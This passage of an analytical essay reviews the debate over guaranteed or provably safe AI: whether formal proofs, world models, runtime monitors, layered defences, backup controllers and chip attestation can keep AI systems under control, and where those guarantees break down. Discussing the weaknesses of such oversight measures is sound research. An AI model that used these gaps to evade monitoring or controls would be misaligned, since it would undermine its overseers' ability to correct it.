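A weaker guarantee can take much less work to establish. When tests resemble real use, five tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 50%, while showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. But nobody can run 300 representative trials of an AGI trying to escape. The hard part there is getting any model that deserves trust, so Dickson may well be right that a weaker guarantee saves little work in that case.

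The modelling problem also remains when the proved bound is tiny. Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million if the world model is accurate, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall chance of failure could be as high as about 1.0001%, and strengthening the proof to a bound of zero would reduce that maximum only to 1%. If an adversary finds what the model left out, every later attack may succeed.

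It isn't clear how anyone would calculate that 1%. Omohundro wrote in the thread that he would like provable estimates of how likely such assumptions are to be true, but thought the philosophical groundwork was missing. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he offered a mailing list a document on how proofs relate to engineering models. Jobst Heitzig replied that proofs apply only to models, and since every model is partly wrong, it was unclear what a "guarantee" guaranteed. Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique catastrophes, and preferred to reason from the worst case.

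Zac Hatfield-Dodds was more sceptical in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model, a specification and a verifier only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds preferred to spend the time studying the threats directly. But a written model at least lets critics see which assumptions to attack, which is useful even when nobody can quantify the chance that those assumptions are wrong.

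### The straw-man charge and the case for layers

The Alignment Forum commenter who accused Dickson of merging the two papers also accused him of attacking a straw man. They found his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, though very uncharitable. But they said he had attacked the idea of proving arbitrary DNA safe, when the actual proposal was to check narrower questions. As evidence, they quoted a list of modest goals, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places or for a limited time.

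The list comes from the 2024 paper, and Dickson should have discussed it. But that paper refers readers to Tegmark and Omohundro for details, so the modest goals come largely from the same people as the extreme claims. The commenter was also wrong to suggest that the DNA proposal was only a narrow one, since the screening example requires a judgement about any sequence. The two papers do differ in scope. *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro that shares its main title with Tegmark's talk, describes the 2023 proposal as one strategy within the broader family of guaranteed safe AI. An objection to proofs of certainty therefore doesn't automatically apply to the whole family.

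Omohundro replied that people were getting the claim backwards. He and his colleagues were saying that if a system guarantees a property, making the proof explicit, where practical, brings many benefits. They were not saying that formal methods could find rules to guarantee any safety property someone might want. This is much more modest than the 2023 paper's promise to counter every risk in a long survey of AI catastrophes.

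Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, was closer to Dickson than most defenders were. In *July 2024 Welcome Edition*, Dougherty (2024) recalled spending years telling people that formal verification was not the answer, and explained that the newer proposals were attractive because they treated safety as a matter of degree. They followed the Swiss cheese approach from safety engineering, which stacks imperfect defences so that one covers the holes in another. The August issue, also posted as a comment in Dickson's thread, agreed with much of his post and disagreed mainly about emphasis. It granted that the 2023 paper had failed to convey this attitude and had sounded too much like a plan to write down what alignment means and prove the software correct. Dougherty thought it might be enough to assure Dickson that proof was one layer among several and that nobody was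 promoting it as a complete solution.

Layering defences can make weak guarantees more useful. If two defences each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the failure rates multiply, so both fail once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds then falls from 63% with one defence to about 1% with two. Dalrymple and colleagues give the same rule for redundant parts. They recommend several layers of protection and consider simple devices such as verified kill switches useful early successes. But an adversary who steals a key that opens both layers removes the benefit. Some advocates also consider proof more important than other layers. Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path" in their title, and Omohundro accepted unproved combinations only as a stopgap.

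The newsletter's next issue, *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), says that even if AI learns to write formally verified code easily, mistakes would move into the specification, and a gap would remain between the specification and the world. It also quotes a commenter on a related post who suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. This name would have prevented some of the argument about 0%, but people would still have disagreed about how small the assumptions can get.

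Martinez Sune had accepted that the most advanced version of guaranteed safe AI might be impossible, but thought it would still be a useful standard for judging current methods. Dickson replied that he would love to see this, and that the discussion should now focus on what the lower levels of the 2024 paper's scales could achieve. He agreed that some methods on those scales escape his limitations. He gave the example of a verifier at level 0, which he said technically counted as guaranteed safe AI. This was a mistake, because the paper's definition requires a quantitative guarantee and level 0 gives none. Dickson expected the lower levels to produce something much like existing safety methods, such as training on human feedback and testing models for bad behaviour, but he thought the work might also lead to unexpected solutions. He said his post had been about the levels that need formal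 verification, and he withdrew none of his five limitations in the thread.

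## Ammann's longer defence and the demand for a demonstration

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes Dickson under most of its headings and also answers Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk. Ammann claims that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment and that no objection so far has undermined this. She does not argue that it is certain to succeed or that it would deal with every danger from AI. Her position is much easier to defend than the claim that provable safety is the only path.

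### Guarantees from incomplete data

Dickson's third limitation was that a proof about the world needs complete data on starting conditions. Ammann replied that this is true for a model that predicts exactly one future, but not for a sound overapproximation, which predicts only a range. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a prediction that can be accurate without being precise. Specialists call such a model sound because everything that follows from it is true. They also call it incomplete because many truths don't follow from it, but a safety guarantee mainly needs soundness.

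Suppose a heater warms a tank by anything from 0 to 3 degrees a minute. Once a minute, a controller reads a thermometer that may be wrong by up to 2 degrees. If the reading is 45 or more, the controller keeps the heater off for the next minute, and the tank never warms up while the heater is off. Assume the true temperature is below 50 at the moment of a reading. If the reading is below 45, the true temperature is below 47, so a minute later it is still below 50. If the reading is 45 or more, the heater goes off and the temperature can't rise. In both cases the tank is below 50 at the next reading, and the same argument covers every minute after that. The argument doesn't require knowing the exact heating rate or the exact starting temperature, as long as the tank starts below 50.

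Ammann also wants models to combine ranges with probabilities. Suppose engineers know only that the heater's switch has at most a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. The verifier can assume the worst case of 0.1%, which gives at most a 3% chance of a failure in 30 days.

Like Omohundro's spring, this answers the demand for complete data, but only while the limits are right. If the heater adds 4 degrees in a minute, the proof no longer guarantees the tank's safety. Ammann proposes a runtime monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious mode when they differ. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat, but adding three springs to the simulation approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges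 that nobody has certified a limit on the error of this approximation, so the robot shows that a simple model can work well but doesn't provide a guarantee. The robot can also lose a point and play on, whereas a monitor on a dangerous system has to detect the model's errors while there is still time to act.

### Weaker proofs and shorter periods

Ammann objected to the assumption that a guarantee is either 100% certain or a mere estimate, and distinguished three kinds of proof. A true-or-false proof establishes whether a statement such as "these two subsystems never run at the same time" is true. A proof of a sound bound establishes a limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a subsystem ever exceeds 15°C. A convergence proof shows only that a calculation would approach a correct bound if run long enough.

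Convergence is a weak guarantee because a proof of it shows that an estimate will eventually be right, but not whether the current figure is. Suppose a program estimates a risk by simulating random scenarios, and one scenario in 10,000 ends in disaster. After 1,000 simulations, there is about a 90% chance that none has ended in disaster and the program's estimate of the risk is zero. After 100,000, the chance of this is about one in 22,000. Ammann acknowledges this limitation and places such proofs at levels 6 and 7 of the verifier scale, below the level that strong guarantees need. Dickson had asked for a guarantee against an AI threat, and would have accepted one that was well short of certain if it was still interesting. Ammann's examples are about machinery, so they don't provide one.

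Ammann had a better answer to Dickson's remark that guarantees might hold only "over short periods of time". A short guarantee can be enough if a simple backup controller can always bring the system to safety. The advanced controller may then take any step, as long as a verifier first shows that the backup could still recover afterwards. Engineers call this the black-box simplex architecture.

For example, suppose a cart is moving at 8 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away, and its backup controller can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v then takes v²/4 metres, or 16 metres at the current speed. The advanced controller's first command is to speed up to 9 metres per second over the next second. The cart would cover 8.5 metres and then need 20.25 metres to stop, a total of 28.75 metres, so the verifier allows the command. The next command is to hold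 that speed for another second. This would leave only 12.5 metres for stopping, less than the 20.25 needed, so the verifier blocks it. The backup controller brakes immediately, and the cart stops 1.25 metres from the wall. The cart never hits the wall, even though the verifier checks only one second of the advanced controller's behaviour at a time.

Ammann adds that this makes the specification easier to write, because the verifier has to check only whether the system can still recover. However, the method needs a safe state to return to. A cart can stop, but there may be no backup controller for the threats that worried Dickson most, because nobody can recall a virus after its release or a false story after millions have read it.

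### Screening a virus, and what Ammann gave up

Dickson had argued that predicting what a new virus does to people requires simulating the whole body for years. Ammann agreed that a precise prediction, such as how many times a person will cough, would require this. But she argued that showing a virus cannot get into human cells is enough to guarantee that it will not infect a human. A program would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. A virus with 10 proteins, checked against 3,000 kinds of surface protein, would need 30,000 small simulations instead of one of a whole body.

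This is an overapproximation because it treats everything that might enter a cell as dangerous, so it would reject some useful sequences, including some gene therapies. Ammann suggests developing antibodies in advance against the proteins the program flags, and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody can work against its protein. She concedes that this is beyond current capabilities.

Her example is the best reply to Dickson's second limitation, because it gives a fairly simple property to check, and the August 2024 exchange had offered none. But the simulations could safely err only by predicting interactions that don't occur. Missing a single real interaction might let a dangerous virus through, and a program that predicts interactions well on average gives no assurance against that.

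The check also covers only one of the two routes to harm that Dickson named. In the other, someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA, so the sequence doesn't have to enter the cell by itself. A successful check would show that a virus cannot infect people unaided, which is a much weaker guarantee than the one in the 2024 paper's screening example.

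In a comment under the post, Omohundro returned to his own proposal, a list of approved sequences. He said that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing some kind of automatic system" to decide which sequences are safe. Ammann had just proposed such a system. The two proposals could work together, with Ammann's system advising the people who approve sequences, but Dickson's second limitation applies only to Ammann's system.

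Ammann thought the approach suited fields that scientists understand well and in which small differences don't quickly grow into large ones. She did not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and she now agreed with Dickson that nobody should expect chatbots with proofs that they never misinform. Nor did she recommend it for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless averages over many people are good enough. She did not claim to solve alignment in full, and she largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can prove much about the internal numbers of a large AI model. That still left substantial applications, including power grids, supply chains, secure hardware and software without exploitable bugs.

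### "Vaporware" and the unpickable lock

No comment under the post is identifiably Dickson's, but Hatfield-Dodds replied briefly. He had turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, although he supported the research as part of a varied portfolio. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees about advanced AI to show that it is important. He called the claim that useful sound overapproximations were feasible "risible" and the programme "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. He wanted to see a demonstration project.

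The complaint about feasibility and importance is fair to the advocates as a group, though Hatfield-Dodds admitted that the two arguments often came from different people. It is less fair to Ammann, who named the domains she had in mind and argued that securing infrastructure there would limit the damage hostile people or AI systems could do. Hatfield-Dodds also said monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a mistake, because monitoring tests whether the model behind the guarantee is right.

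His doubt about overapproximations is more serious, because ranges can widen until they are useless. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges must allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input into ten pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. That takes little computation for one input, but splitting each of 100 inputs into ten pieces produces 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Cleverer methods track how quantities are related, but another commenter still expected the ranges to become meaningless in large neural networks. The first commenter conceded that bounding such networks might not be fruitful, and wanted the AI to write a simpler program for each task and prove that program safe. The second thought such systems could not compete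 with unrestricted ones.

Under Ammann's post, a commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover, and how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. Nobody gave a figure for the share. On psychology, someone suggested assuming that people are safe from any message below a certain length, but added that nobody yet knows what that length should be.

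Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, no researcher the commenter knew of had promised a major project for that year, and several had deliberately chosen to do conceptual work until AI tools improved. Others defended the narrower aim of secure software. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great and said it could be part of an AI safety agenda, but was not really one itself. A commenter replied that the leading AI companies could not yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, which makes computer security hard to separate from AI safety.

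Hatfield-Dodds had already put money on his doubts. Among the demonstration projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro listed in *Provably Safe AI* was a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux" and staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a commenter who had co-written the 2024 paper. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has formally verified that a lock design cannot be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
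- If such a lock exists, the co-author wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

The design also has to allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. Ignoring the charity clause, the co-author breaks even at a one-in-11 chance of winning, or about 9%. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede.

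In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline, there was no sign of a verified design. The engineer Shane Wighton had built a lock that was meant to be unpickable. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) describes how turning its key moves the whole mechanism out of reach of any tool. A commenter had recommended a similar principle for the verified lock, separating the part that senses the key from the part that checks it. A clever design would still need a formal proof to win the bet.

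A lock is among the simplest physical objects that have to withstand an adversary, so the lack of a verified one after more than two years is evidence against physical guarantees arriving early. It is weaker evidence that such guarantees are impossible, because nobody seems to have made a serious attempt. Hatfield-Dodds had listed the lack of a serious attempt among the ways he expected the project to fail.

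### How far AI has helped

In August 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. If anything, the experts were too cautious, since AI systems have now produced Lean-checked proofs of major open problems. This progress only slightly weakens Dickson's fourth limitation, which was about models and specifications.

Ammann expected AI assistants to draft parts of a model, suggest corrections and derive surprising consequences from it that would help human experts find gaps. She didn't want AI to do the whole job, because a mistaken or scheming system could corrupt the model. Her evidence included WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes a program describing how its environment works, though its environments were simple simulated worlds.

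Suppose an AI drafts a million-line model and an expert can check 500 lines an hour. The check would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work and far less than the millions of hours Dickson counted. So AI could make a large difference without being superintelligent. However, the expert also has to notice what the model leaves out, which can take much longer than reading what it contains.

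The clearest progress has been in software. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI could write code with a proof of correctness in 82% of attempts in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. These figures measure how often the code met its specification, not whether the specification was right.

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe the same division of labour in software already in use. Their tools translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, existing libraries supply the specifications, and AI systems find the proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work in Lean on new code for the cryptographic library used in Windows and Azure. This work supports Omohundro's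 and Ammann's hopes for secure infrastructure, but cryptography is an unusually favourable case because its standards already define mathematically what the code should compute.

AI's success in mathematics does not automatically carry over even to software verification. Lummis (2026), announcing a talk on this problem in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, noted that the techniques behind the most impressive AI proofs cannot be applied directly to verifying programs.

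AI has also begun to help turn informal arguments into formal ones. For *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA*, a human wrote a detailed outline of a security proof for a data-sharing scheme, and AI translated much of it into Lean. The author warns that the result applies to an abstract scheme, rests on assumptions about the scheme's building blocks and does not prove any production version secure. Here too, a person had already worked out precisely what to prove. None of these projects had to describe a body or a busy street, so they don't settle Dickson's doubt about modelling the physical world.

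The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on that harder part through its Safeguarded AI programme, under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post about the programme's founding document, put the budget at £10 million to £50 million over three years. According to Ammann, some of the money pays for a modelling language that can combine probabilities with ranges. The commenter who objected to "vaporware" cited ARIA's projects as tests of whether the approach works.

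### Which machine does the proof describe?

In the 2024 thread, Omohundro wrote that a formal proof "eliminates all that need for trust", because a chip's user can check the proof without trusting the company that designed the chip. He was right about the design, but Dickson's fifth limitation was about the manufactured chip, and a proof about a design cannot show that the factory followed the design.

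Software has a smaller version of the same problem. Klaus and colleagues' proofs are about a Lean translation of the Rust code. If the translation is wrong or a compiler later makes a mistake, the program that runs may differ from the one in the proof.

Ammann accepted more of Dickson's objection than Omohundro had. She proposed using cryptography to tie a proof certificate to a particular system, with special hardware such as flexHEG, a proposed security mechanism for AI chips. She added that people would need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

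In a simple version, each chip leaves the factory with its own secret key. A user sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, and the user can compare the fingerprint with the one in the proof. This would help even with a chatbot accessed over the internet, which Dickson thought was impossible to check. The user would no longer have to take the AI company's word for which program is running, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody had extracted the key.

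To protect the key from theft, Omohundro proposed hardware like Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's chips, with added tamper sensors that provably work. A commenter pointed out that such enclaves already sell well without any proof of security, because few buyers face a determined adversary. A government hiding a banned AI project would be such an adversary, and it would have the chips in its own buildings.

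Ammann also answered Dickson's doubt that AI companies would accept intrusive inspections. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With one, a company might show that it had trained a model within an agreed limit on computation while keeping its methods secret. But such a proof relies on the recorded amount of computation, so inspectors would still have to visit to check that the meters were genuine and that no unmetered chips were running elsewhere, though they might not need to take machines apart or read the company's code.
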